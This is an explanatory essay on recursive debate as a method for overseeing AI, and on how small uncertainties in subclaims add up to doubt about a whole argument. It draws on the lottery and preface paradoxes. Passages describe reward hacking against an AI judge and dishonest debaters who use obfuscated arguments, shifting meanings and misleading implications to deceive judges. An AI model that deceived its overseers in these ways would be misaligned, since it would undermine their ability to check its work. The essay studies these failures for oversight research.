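# Error accumulation when debate subclaims are only probably true

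## How a recursive debate works

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. In its recursive form, one debater splits a claim into smaller subclaims and the other disputes one of them. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to check.

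The scheme assumes that if a claim is false, at least one of its parts is false, so an honest opponent always has something to attack. This holds for proofs, but most arguments outside mathematics have parts that are only probably true. Small doubts about many parts can then add up to a large doubt about the whole, even when no single part looks wrong.

### Why the judge needs help

Training needs a signal that separates good output from bad, and for many tasks people can supply it. When a person can do the task, the system can learn by imitation. For other tasks, such as teaching a robot to do a backflip, nobody can do the task by hand but a person can recognise success. Irving and colleagues had in mind harder tasks, such as a very large code change, where a person can neither do the work nor tell whether the finished answer is right. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work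 *scalable oversight*.

A judge who is too weak for the task adds noise, and also teaches the system under training to make errors that the judge misses, because the system learns whatever wins approval. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured it in reinforcement learning on the verdicts of an AI judge (RLAIF). They trained a Google language model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and used the true answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval rose during training while the share of correct solutions fell. They then also trained the model as a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked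 at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. This modest gain depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length.

There is also some evidence that debate helps human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with a total of 507 participants and found that reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results were mixed when weaker AI models did the judging. Both teams used short debates over a single answer, and neither had the debaters split a claim into parts and then split those parts again. Their results therefore bear on whether debate helps a judge at all, but they don't test the recursive scheme.

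### A dispute over a code change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate over a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. One AI system, the *proponent* (Alice, A or the prover in the papers), has written the change and defends it. A second system, the *challenger* (Bob, B or the estimator), looks for faults. The *judge* is a human, or a model that imitates human verdicts to save human time.

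The proponent claims that the change is correct. The challenger replies that one function in it returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proponent defends the function by tracing it on that input, step by step, to the correct value. The challenger accepts every step except a call to a library (ready-made code that the project reuses), and denies that the library behaves as the proponent claims. The proponent points to the library's documentation. The challenger answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge then looks up the version number and names the winner, without having read the change or needing to understand most of it.

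Theorists formalize this kind of exchange. At each turn the proponent offers a *decomposition*, which consists of a set of subclaims and an *aggregation rule* that determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims. The classic rule is that all the subclaims must be true, but looser rules are possible. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent doing social science and trying to justify a statistical assumption. A reader would accept the assumption if most of the published papers in the field were correct and supported it, so each subclaim concerns one paper and the rule is a majority vote. Li and colleagues require any rule to return the right answer to the claim whenever it receives the right answers to the subclaims. In their protocol the parties agree on the rule beforehand, and a proponent whose stated answers do not yield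 the claim under that rule loses immediately. Each split therefore requires a small check, in addition to the decision at the end.

The *width*, q, is the number of subclaims at each split, and the *depth*, d, is the number of successive splits. A *leaf* is a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly.

With q = 10 and d = 3, the claim that the code change works might split into ten subclaims about ten functions, each of those into ten steps of a trace, and each step into ten facts it relies on, such as the version of a library. To check the argument exhaustively, a judge would have to decide all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 leaves. In the debate, the challenger picks one function, then one step, then one fact, and the judge decides only that leaf. By then the proponent has stated 30 subclaims. With a depth of six, the tree would have a million leaves, but the proponent would state only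 60 subclaims and the judge would still decide one leaf. In general, the tree has q^d leaves, but the proponent states only q × d subclaims along the path the challenger picks.

The judge checks only one leaf in a thousand, but that leaf is useful evidence because the challenger chooses it. The challenger gains only by winning, so it should attack the weakest point it can find. If that point holds up, the judge has some reason to trust the 999 leaves that nobody opened. A leaf chosen at random would be nearly worthless as evidence, because if exactly one leaf were false, a random path would reach it only one time in a thousand. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better. For this to work, the challenger must stick to its choice. A debater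 who drops one line of attack and starts another is treated as having conceded, since otherwise the debate would spread across the whole tree.

Debate is a training method. Once training is over, the system can give its answer without running a debate.

### The theorem of 2018

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the proponent claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must then say how many lie in each half, and its two figures must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Suppose it correctly claims 15 primes up to 50, but claims 11 from 51 to 100, where there are 10. The challenger disputes the upper half. The proponent splits that into 7 primes from 51 to 75 and 4 from 76 to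 100, and the challenger disputes the 7, since the true number is 6. At most five further halvings leave a single number, say 57, which the proponent must now claim is prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19, and the challenger wins. For the primes up to a billion, the debate would need about 30 halvings, and the judge would still only have to check sums and test one number.

The theorem generalises this to any problem in the class PSPACE. For each one, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom debate between perfect players always ends with the right answer. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, the usual standard for a manageable computation. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. It includes perfect play at Go with a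 cap on the number of moves, and the exact prime count.

The proof is short, because complexity theorists already knew that every yes-or-no question x in PSPACE amounts to a statement of the form

∃a₁ ∀a₂ ∃a₃ … H(x, a₁, a₂, a₃, …) = 1.

The answer to a question x is yes if the proponent has a move a₁ such that, whatever move a₂ the challenger makes, the proponent has a further move a₃, and so on, until the judge H looks at the question and all the moves and answers yes. The debaters take turns making these moves. A perfect proponent wins if the answer to x is yes, and a perfect challenger wins if it is no. A judge without debaters can settle only problems that are easy to solve (the class P). A judge who inspects one proposed solution can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check once found (NP). Further rounds of replies extend this to PSPACE.

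Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later counted how many bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, the judge has to read, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). In one of their protocols, a debater writes out every elementary operation of a computation and the opponent names one that went wrong. If there are about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the opponent named and three more to learn its result and two inputs, for a total of 23. They proved that for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

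The theorem assumes much more about the debaters than about the judge. It gives them unlimited computing power, so that the challenger can always find the flaw. In the prime-counting example, the challenger had to know that the true number was 6 to dispute the figure of 7. That is trivial for numbers up to 100, but for numbers of up to n bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^30 at 200 bits. They call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They also note that they modelled the judge as free of error.

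In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. They also doubt that any machine will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and think an AI's advantage over people more likely comes from what it has learned about the world. Li and colleagues point out that locating the flawed subclaim can take far more computation than producing the subclaims did. A proponent can exploit this gap with an *obfuscated argument*, which both debaters know contains a flaw but neither can feasibly locate it. This is a serious objection to reading the theorem as a guarantee about real systems, since every real debater has bounded computing power.

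### What a probability means here

A debater with bounded computing power must often answer "probably" where an unbounded one could answer yes or no. Here a *probability* is a degree of confidence in a claim, given what the debater knows and can compute, whether the claim concerns a settled fact or a chance event.

Factoring provides an example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) use it in a similar way. A fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors, and for suitably chosen numbers nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose such a number is the product of two primes, ten ranges cover all the places where the smaller prime could be, and neither debater has any reason to favor one range over another. A sensible debater then gives a probability of 90% to the claim "the smaller prime is not in the fourth range". The prime's location is fixed,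 so a debater able to factor the number would say 0% or 100%. The 90% reflects the debater's inability to factor it. By contrast, a debater would give a 50% probability to a fair coin landing heads, and more computing power may not help at all with that prediction.

The *uncertainty* of a claim is one minus its probability, so here it is 10%.

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one claim, assuming that another is true. For claims A and B, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. Suppose 10 of 100 earlier code changes failed in production. Twenty of the 100 relied on an outdated library, and 8 of those 20 failed. Based on these records, a new change has a 10% probability of failing. If it relies on the outdated library, the probability is 8/20, or 40%.

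Two claims are *independent* when the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other, or P(A | B) = P(A). The probability that both are true is then the product of their separate probabilities. For example, two studies might each have a 10% probability of being wrong. If separate teams used separate data, so that an error in one study doesn't change the probability of an error in the other, the probability that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both teams used the same data set, one fault in the data could make both studies wrong, and the probability that both are wrong could be as high as 10%.

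## Why a false claim must have a false part when the argument is deductive

An argument is deductively *valid* when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. So if a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. Recursive debate relies on this fact to give the challenger a false premise to attack.

### The proof

Take a claim x and subclaims y₁ to y_q, and suppose that

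if y₁ and y₂ and … and y_q are all true, then x is true.

In a deductive argument for a claim x, if all the subclaims are true, then x is true. This is equivalent to its contrapositive, that if x is false, then at least one subclaim is false.

A valid argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. For example, "57 is not prime, because all even numbers above 2 are not prime and 57 is even" is valid and its conclusion is true, but the premise that 57 is even is false. A challenger who exposes a false premise has refuted the argument, but the conclusion may still be true.

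A decomposition is *deductive* if it meets the stricter condition that Li and colleagues set for aggregation rules: right answers to the subclaims always yield the right answer to the claim. This extends the proof to any such rule. Let M be the rule, gᵢ the correct answer to subclaim yᵢ, and zᵢ the proponent's answer. Then

M(g₁, …, g_q) = the correct answer to x,

M(z₁, …, z_q) = the proponent's answer to x.

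The first line is that condition, and the second holds because the proponent would otherwise have lost at once. If the proponent is wrong about x, at least one of its answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because if they were all correct, the two left-hand sides would be equal and it would be right about x. With a majority rule over five papers, for example, a proponent might say that papers 1, 2 and 3 support a result and that 4 and 5 do not. If most of the five do not support it, at least one of the three "yes" answers is wrong.

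By induction, the same reasoning applies at every level of the tree. If the proponent is wrong about the top claim, it is wrong about some subclaim. When it splits that subclaim, it must be wrong about one of the new parts. After d splits, it is wrong about a leaf, which the judge can decide.

### A route with four bridges

Suppose a proponent claims that a 40-tonne lorry may legally drive from a depot to a port. The route crosses four bridges, with weight limits of 44, 50, 38 and 42 tonnes, so the claim is false.

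The proponent splits the claim into two statements, that the lorry may cross the first two bridges and that it may cross the last two. The challenger disputes the second statement. The proponent then has to say that the lorry may cross the third bridge and the fourth. The challenger picks the third, and the judge reads the sign, which shows 38 tonnes. Admitting the problem with the third bridge would not have helped the proponent, because its answers would then have contradicted its claim about the last two.

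### What has to be true for this to work

The proof works only if the subclaims guarantee the claim and each subclaim is definitely true or false. To use it, a challenger must also be able to dispute the inference itself and find the part that is wrong.

If the route had a fifth bridge with a limit of 30 tonnes and the proponent left it out, the subclaims about the other bridges could all be true while the claim was false. In formal problems, the way a claim is divided can rule out such an omission. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, repeatedly halve the record of a computation. Eight consecutive steps are correct exactly when the first four and the last four are correct, so the two halves cover everything the claim depends on.

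When an argument is made in ordinary language, a false claim need not have a false part. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe experiments from 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made statements that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues had already noted a similar difficulty with simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater can choose the chance events so that each step is plausible but the final state is extremely improbable. Some conclusions may have no suitable decomposition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines an argument that an AI system is safe, warns that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and mentions research taste and research plans as hard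 to defend deductively.

Another problem is that the argument needs every subclaim to be either true or false. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives the example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence may be neither true nor false. If a subclaim can be neither, then "not all the subclaims are true" no longer implies "one of them is false".

Ambiguity is the more common form of this problem. One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change and the subclaim is false. If it means only the ice, the subclaim is true but doesn't show that the tub overflows. The argument has a flaw under either meaning,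 as the proof requires. The debater avoided refutation by switching meanings once it was clear which part was under attack.

To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced *cross-examination*. The challenger questions a copy of the proponent, saved when it made the statement, so the copy cannot adapt its answer to the later attack. One of their examples is the false claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The proponent gets five by adding three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, the second figure is wrong, because only 7 is left. If it includes 5, the figure is right, but the two figures cannot be added because both count 5. Cross-examination makes the proponent settle on a meaning, so the challenger knows whether to attack the second figure or the addition.

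A debater can attack the addition only if the rules allow objections to an inference. The 2019 rules did, since a debater could object to the overall structure of an argument as well as to particular statements in it. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the problem that arises without this option, which they called misleading implications. The proponent's statements are all correct but suggest a false conclusion, and the challenger must pick one of them to dispute. To address this, they added a "meta-debate" question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The challenger can choose this question for the next round, as it could a subclaim.

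In the bridge example, the challenger would accept what the proponent says about the four bridges and dispute whether it shows that the lorry can reach the port. The next round would be about whether there is a fifth bridge, which the judge can settle with a map. Logically, the remedy adds one more part to the argument, the statement J:

if the subclaims are as stated, then x.

The subclaims and J together always imply x. If x is false, then J or at least one of the subclaims must be false, so when the original subclaims are all true, J is the false part.

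Li and colleagues check the inference before the debate continues. Their aggregation rule may reject a decomposition, and a debater who proposes a rejected one loses. The rule must accept only decompositions that people can easily verify are deductive, so it may reject some correct ones that are hard to verify. The meta-debate question instead lets the debaters argue about them.

### A false part that nobody can find

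The proof shows only that a false part exists. It is a separate assumption that the challenger can find it, one that Irving and colleagues took for granted in the prime-counting debate.

Barnes and Christiano show the difference with an example in formal logic. "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, the proponent picks a statement A that has a 50% probability of being true, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false: A ⇒ F if A is true, and A otherwise.

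Call A ⇒ F by the single letter D. The proponent now picks two more statements with a probability of 50%, B and C. It supports A with "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A", and D with "C ⇒ D" and "(C ⇒ D) ⇒ D". Both steps are valid, and the argument now has four leaves. Exactly one of them is false, and A, B and C determine which:

| A | B | C | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | B ⇒ A |
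| false | false | either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | either | true | C ⇒ D |
| true | either | false | (C ⇒ D) ⇒ D |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of 25%. A challenger that knows F is false also knows that one leaf is false, but without more information about A, B and C it can only guess which one, with a one-in-four chance of being right. The proponent can keep splitting claims in this way, and after ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 leaves, of which exactly one is still false.

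The proof is valid whatever the challenger can evaluate, but the difficulty of the search depends on what it can evaluate. If the challenger can recognise a wrong answer anywhere in the tree, it can follow the wrong answers down, examining at most q subclaims at each of the d splits, or q × d in total (20 for the ten splits above). If it can evaluate only leaves, it may have to examine all q^d of them.

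### Making an inductive argument deductive

Most arguments about the world are *inductive*, meaning that their premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Adding a premise such as J makes such an argument deductive. Philosophers of argument have long debated this move, which Xie (2020) identifies as the method of "reconstructive deductivism". Bermejo-Luque (2020) points out in *What is Wrong with Deductivism?* that it is always available, because one can join all the premises into a single "if", put the conclusion after "then", and add the result to the premises.

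Some objections to adding a premise that makes an argument deductive concern ordinary speakers. Godden (2005), in *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, argues that doing so is justified only if the person arguing is, or ought to be, aiming at deductive proof. That matters little here, since the designers of a debate can require the proponent to meet that standard, and the certainty of the added premise matters more.

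Suppose five trials found that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the proponent concludes that the drug works. For each trial, the proponent offers the subclaim that it was sound and found an effect. All five subclaims could be true even if the drug doesn't work, because the results might have been a coincidence, for instance, or other trials might have found nothing and gone unpublished. So the proponent adds J: "if all five trials were sound and found an effect, the drug works". The argument is now valid, so if the drug doesn't work, at least one of the five subclaims or J must be false.

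But suppose the judge has checked the trials and all five statements about them are true. The added premise, J, is then true exactly when the drug works, so it has the same probability as the conclusion. If nine in ten drugs with a record like this work, and the debaters know nothing else about this one, both have a probability of 90%. Adding J has moved the 10% of doubt from the inference to a premise. A challenger who disputes J is therefore asking the judge to decide the original question of whether the drug works.

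The proponent can split J further, for example into the claims that no trial went unpublished and that the patients in the trials resembled those who will take the drug. But getting from these claims back to J requires another added premise, which may also be uncertain. Lewis Carroll published a similar puzzle in 1895, in which someone accepts the premises of an argument but demands a further premise to license each inference, without end. Bermejo-Luque reports that critics of deductivism cite Carroll to show that the added conditional does not play the same role as an ordinary premise. Defenders answer that it can play a different role and still be useful for assessing the argument. In a debate, the regress has to stop at an inference the judge will accept without further support.

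Adding the premise is still useful because it commits the speaker to an assumption that others can challenge. Shecaira (2018) recommends it for this reason in *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*. His example is "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted". Adding "if Jones is a politician, he is not to be trusted" makes the argument valid but explains nothing. Adding "no politician can be trusted" gives a reason, but few people would accept it. After some questioning, the speaker might settle for a narrower rule about politicians who make optimistic predictions in an election year. In the same way, J draws attention to the possibility of unpublished trials, which a list of five sound trials does not.

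The rule "Every drug with five sound, positive trials works" would have the same problem as the rule about politicians, because it is false if even one such drug does not work.

The wording of the conclusion can also hide the added premise. In the drug example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most of the scientific literature supports the drug's efficacy. Correct answers about the individual studies settle that claim by counting, so the decomposition is deductive. Concluding that the drug itself works requires J again. The social-science example from Li and colleagues goes further, because it uses the vote to settle whether the statistical assumption is justified, which amounts to assuming that the majority of a literature is never misleading on that point.

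The proponent could instead weaken the added premise so that it is less likely to be false. In *Inference Claims*, Hitchcock (2017) allows the general rule behind an argument to hold with a qualification such as "probably". "If five sound trials find an effect, the drug probably works" may well be true, and adding it makes the argument valid. But the conclusion is now only that the drug probably works. If the drug turns out not to work, the premises and that conclusion can all still have been true.

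## How nearly certain subclaims can support a false conclusion

When each subclaim is likely but not certain, a challenger who disputes any one of them will usually lose, even if the argument as a whole is weak. How weak it is depends on how many subclaims there are, how uncertain each one is, and whether they tend to fail together.

### Three kinds of error

A long argument can go wrong through a hidden falsehood, slight overconfidence about many subclaims, or small inaccuracies in many quantities. Discussions of error often fail to distinguish these, but only a hidden falsehood always gives the challenger a plainly false subclaim to attack.

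The only error in the lorry's route to the port was a false claim about one bridge, hidden among true ones. A valid argument for a false conclusion always contains at least one false subclaim, however plausible it looks.

Slight overconfidence can compound, as with a rocket whose ten parts must all work. Test records support a probability of 95% for each part, but the proponent gives 99%. If the parts fail independently, the chance of a successful launch is 90% by the proponent's figures (0.99^10) but only 60% by the test records (0.95^10). Each of the proponent's figures is wrong by four percentage points, which a judge looking at one part might dismiss as a quibble.

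Whether any subclaim here is false depends on the wording. If the subclaims are "part 1 will work", "part 2 will work" and so on, and the launch fails, then at least one is false, though perhaps nobody could have known which. If each subclaim is that a part has a 99% probability of working, all ten are false by a small margin. If the proponent says only that each part will very probably work, a judge could reasonably call all ten statements true, even though "the launch will very probably succeed" is false. The flaw is then in the inference, because each part can be very likely to work without it being very likely that all ten will.

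Errors in quantities can compound in the same way. Suppose the proponent forecasts a firm's revenue in twenty years by multiplying this year's revenue by twenty yearly growth factors, each 5% too high. The forecast is then 1.05^20, or about 2.65, times the true value. If the proponent presents the factors as exact, all twenty are false, but refuting one hardly helps because the other nineteen still inflate the forecast to about 2.53 times the true value. If the proponent claims only that each factor is right to within 5%, all twenty subclaims are true, but it is false to infer that the forecast is also right to within 5%. A challenger can refute that inference by multiplying the errors, provided the rules allow inferences to be disputed.

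The direction of the errors matters too. If ten factors are 5% too high and ten are 5% too low, the forecast is only about 2.5% below the true value. Honest mistakes may cancel like this, but a dishonest proponent can make every error favor its conclusion.

### Adding up the uncertainties

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, starts from someone who recognises that an argument is valid and thinks, without being sure, that its premises are true. She asks what this person should then think about the conclusion. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out much of the answer. His basic theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits originally to Patrick Suppes, is that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If U stands for uncertainty and the subclaims y₁ to y_q together imply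 x, then

U(x) ≤ U(y₁) + U(y₂) + … + U(y_q).

The proof starts from the fact, which recursive debate relies on, that x is false only if at least one subclaim is false. The probability that x is false therefore cannot exceed the probability that at least one subclaim is false, which cannot exceed the sum of the subclaims' probabilities of being false. If these probabilities are all zero, the theorem reduces to the ordinary rule that certain premises give a certain conclusion.

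In some arguments, the conclusion's uncertainty is exactly the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Suppose a mechanic reasons from "the valve or the pump has failed" and "either the valve has not failed or the pump has" to "the pump has failed". The two premises cannot both be false, because the first is false only if the valve is sound and the second only if it has failed. So if their uncertainties are 1/7 and 2/7, the uncertainty of the conclusion is 3/7.

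More often, the sum of the premises' uncertainties is only an upper bound on the conclusion's uncertainty. According to Adams and Levine's 1975 paper *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal this sum if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them. In that case, if the sum is 1 or more, the conclusion may have zero probability of being true.

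The number of premises therefore matters as much as their quality. If an argument has three premises, each with an uncertainty of 1%, its conclusion is at least 97% probable. Adams and Levine remark that people who reason from two, three or four premises, as in most textbook examples, are unlikely to reach a highly improbable conclusion. But if each premise has uncertainty ε and the conclusion needs them all, its guaranteed minimum probability falls to zero once there are 1/ε premises, which is 20 premises at 5% uncertainty and 100 at 1%.

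### The range for a conjunction

Under the rule that all the subclaims must be true, the claim is their *conjunction*, "y₁ and y₂ and … and y_n". If the subclaims have probabilities p₁ to p_n, the probability of the conjunction lies between two limits that mathematicians name after Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, p_n.

The lower limit restates Adams's sum in terms of probabilities. The upper limit holds because a conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable part.

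Ten subclaims each have a 95% probability of being true if there are twenty equally likely scenarios and each subclaim is false in exactly one. If each is false in a different scenario, all ten are true in only ten of the twenty, a probability of 50%. If they are all false in the same scenario, the probability that all ten are true is 95%. If the subclaims are independent, it is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

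| Subclaims | Guaranteed minimum | If independent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 100 at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 at 0.999 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 at 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |

If a hundred subclaims each have a 99% probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0 to 99%. When the subclaims' error probabilities add up to a small total, as in the last row, the probability that all of them are true is nearly the same whether the errors are independent or arranged in the worst possible way.

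Large debates require very reliable leaves. A tree with a width of 10 and a depth of 3 has 1,000 leaves. If the top claim needs all of them, their separate probabilities can guarantee that it is 90% probable only if the average leaf has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being false. At a depth of six, the limit is one in ten million. A human judge is unlikely to be that reliable even when looking up the version number of a library.

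The upper limit applies only to the conjunction of the subclaims. A claim that merely follows from its subclaims can be more probable than their conjunction, because there may be other grounds for believing it.

### Kyburg's lottery

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg used a lottery to show the problem with accepting highly probable statements one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives a version with 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Suppose it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 99%. Ticket 1 has a 99% probability of losing, so it is rational to believe that it will lose. The same is true of each of the other 99 tickets.

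A second rule is that anyone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q may rationally believe "p and q". Philosophers call this *agglomeration*, or closure under conjunction. Applying it 99 times to the separate beliefs that each ticket will lose leads to the belief that all 100 will lose. But it is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, since one is certain to. Applying the rule once more leads to belief in a contradiction, that every ticket will lose and one will win.

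The lottery is the worst case in the table. Each of its 100 subclaims, of the form "this ticket will lose," has an uncertainty of 1%. No two of them can be false together, so the uncertainties add up to 100%, and exactly one subclaim is certain to be false even though each is very probably true. The lottery is also a hidden falsehood, because there is no evidence about which subclaim is the false one.

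Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. The proponent in a debate claims that no ticket will win, and offers one subclaim per ticket. Both debaters and the judge know that the claim is false, but the challenger must pick a single ticket's subclaim to dispute. The challenger has a 1% chance of winning the debate if the judge waits for the draw, and no chance if the judge decides beforehand and accepts any subclaim that is very probable.

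Splitting the claim in stages produces subclaims that are clearly doubtful at first but nearly certain by the end. The statement that no ticket from 1 to 50 will win has a probability of only 50%, and nobody would accept it. The probability rises to 75% for 25 tickets and 99% for a single ticket. A judge who decides only the leaf sees the statement about the single ticket. Two or three levels higher, the judge would have had good reason to reject the proponent's claim, but the subclaims there were still too large to check directly.

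### Makinson's preface

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, found the same conflict in ordinary scholarly life, without the lottery's equal chances and guaranteed winner. His example is the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who thanked his colleagues in the preface to a 1952 textbook and added that the errors in the book were not their fault. Wilder presumably believed each statement he had written, or he would have corrected it. Yet he also believed that some of them were false, and with good reason, since authors learn from readers and reviewers that their earlier books contained mistakes. A reprint of the textbook thirty years later included three pages of corrections.

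The author's beliefs cannot all be true, because if every statement in the body of the book is true, the admission in the preface is false. Still, each belief seems rational on its own, and an author who claimed to have written a book with no errors would seem less rational.

Makinson's paradox doesn't require a threshold for belief or knowledge of how many errors a book contains, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. If a book makes 500 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that it contains no errors is about 0.7%. Wilder's book was about the foundations of mathematics, so the problem also arises where the truth of a statement doesn't depend on chance and the only doubt is whether the author got it right.

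The preface also shows that evidence against a whole may not be evidence against any particular part. An author's record of past mistakes is a strong reason to doubt that the new book is free of errors, but almost no reason to doubt the statement on page 214. A challenger in a recursive debate may be in the same position. It might know that arguments of this length from this proponent usually contain a mistake, but the rules require it to name a subclaim, and it doesn't know which one is wrong. So a judge who has found each statement acceptable on its own doesn't yet have a reason to accept all of them together.

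### Responses to the paradoxes

In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven presents the lottery paradox as a conflict between three individually attractive principles. The first permits believing what is highly probable, the second permits believing the conjunction of one's rational beliefs, and the third forbids believing an explicit contradiction. Most responses reject or restrict one of the first two.

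Kyburg rejected agglomeration. He held that a person may believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without being entitled to believe that all of them will. On his view, a rational person can hold a large set of beliefs that cannot all be true together, but cannot believe a single statement that cannot be true. Many philosophers came to agree with him after the preface paradox appeared.

The usual objection to tolerating inconsistency is that people refute one another by showing that their beliefs are inconsistent, and if inconsistency is tolerable, it is unclear why anyone refuted this way should change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradoxes suggests a reply on Kyburg's behalf, that inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread thinly over many beliefs but becomes a problem when it is confined to a few. Adams's sum supports this reply. If four statements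 cannot all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 100%, so at least one has a probability of 75% or less and deserves suspicion. If a thousand statements cannot all be true, each one can still have a probability of 99.9%.

Kyburg's answer is a bigger problem for debate than for everyday belief. A scholar can hold thousands of beliefs without needing their conjunction. But if a debate requires all subclaims to be true, their conjunction is the claim in dispute, and without agglomeration, accepting each subclaim does not commit the judge to accepting the conjunction. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson later called the conjunction of conclusions unreliable in uncertain inference but partly rehabilitated it as a "lossy" rule. Adams's sum gives one way to track the loss, since each added statement can lower the conjunction's certainty by up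 to that statement's own uncertainty.

In his original 1965 answer, Makinson instead distinguished between the rationality of each belief in a set and the rationality of the set as a whole. On this view, the book's author has shown only that each belief is rational, and the set is not. Makinson accepted the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them. This removes the paradox, but it doesn't help the author choose which beliefs to change, and a challenger has to make that same choice.

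Others would keep agglomeration and demand a higher probability before accepting anything. But any fixed threshold below 100% fails if the lottery is large enough. At 99.9%, a lottery with 1,000 tickets brings the contradiction back. Some philosophers have therefore proposed that high probability justifies acceptance unless some further formal condition defeats it, which might let them exclude claims about lottery tickets while keeping ordinary beliefs. Douven and Williamson argued in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (2006) that a broad class of such proposals is trivial, because they amount to saying that a probability of 100% is enough for acceptance. The philosopher Martin Smith has pointed out that even a threshold of 100% leads to inconsistent beliefs in a lottery with infinitely many tickets.

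A threshold that depends on the number of premises does work. If the uncertainty of each of n premises is below ε/n, the uncertainty of the conclusion stays below ε. The designers of a debate know the width and depth of the tree, so they could set such a threshold in advance. In practice, however, few empirical facts would meet the threshold for a tree of 1,000 leaves, which is a thousand times as strict as the threshold for a single statement.

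The remaining response is to stop sorting statements into accepted and rejected and to reason with probabilities throughout. Someone who does this assigns 99% to "ticket 1 will lose" and 0% to "all the tickets will lose" without contradiction. In the preface case, an author can likewise be 99% sure of each statement and nearly sure that the book contains an error.

This is the cleanest solution in theory, but it requires more information than a list of separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic notes that the probability of "A and B" is not a function of the probabilities of A and B. If ten subclaims each have a probability of 95%, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and only knowledge of how the subclaims depend on one another can narrow that range. A debate that uses probabilities needs a source for this knowledge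 and a way to handle errors in the stated probabilities. The judge still has to name a winner at the end, so the verdict still involves some form of acceptance.

### When the conclusion does not need every premise

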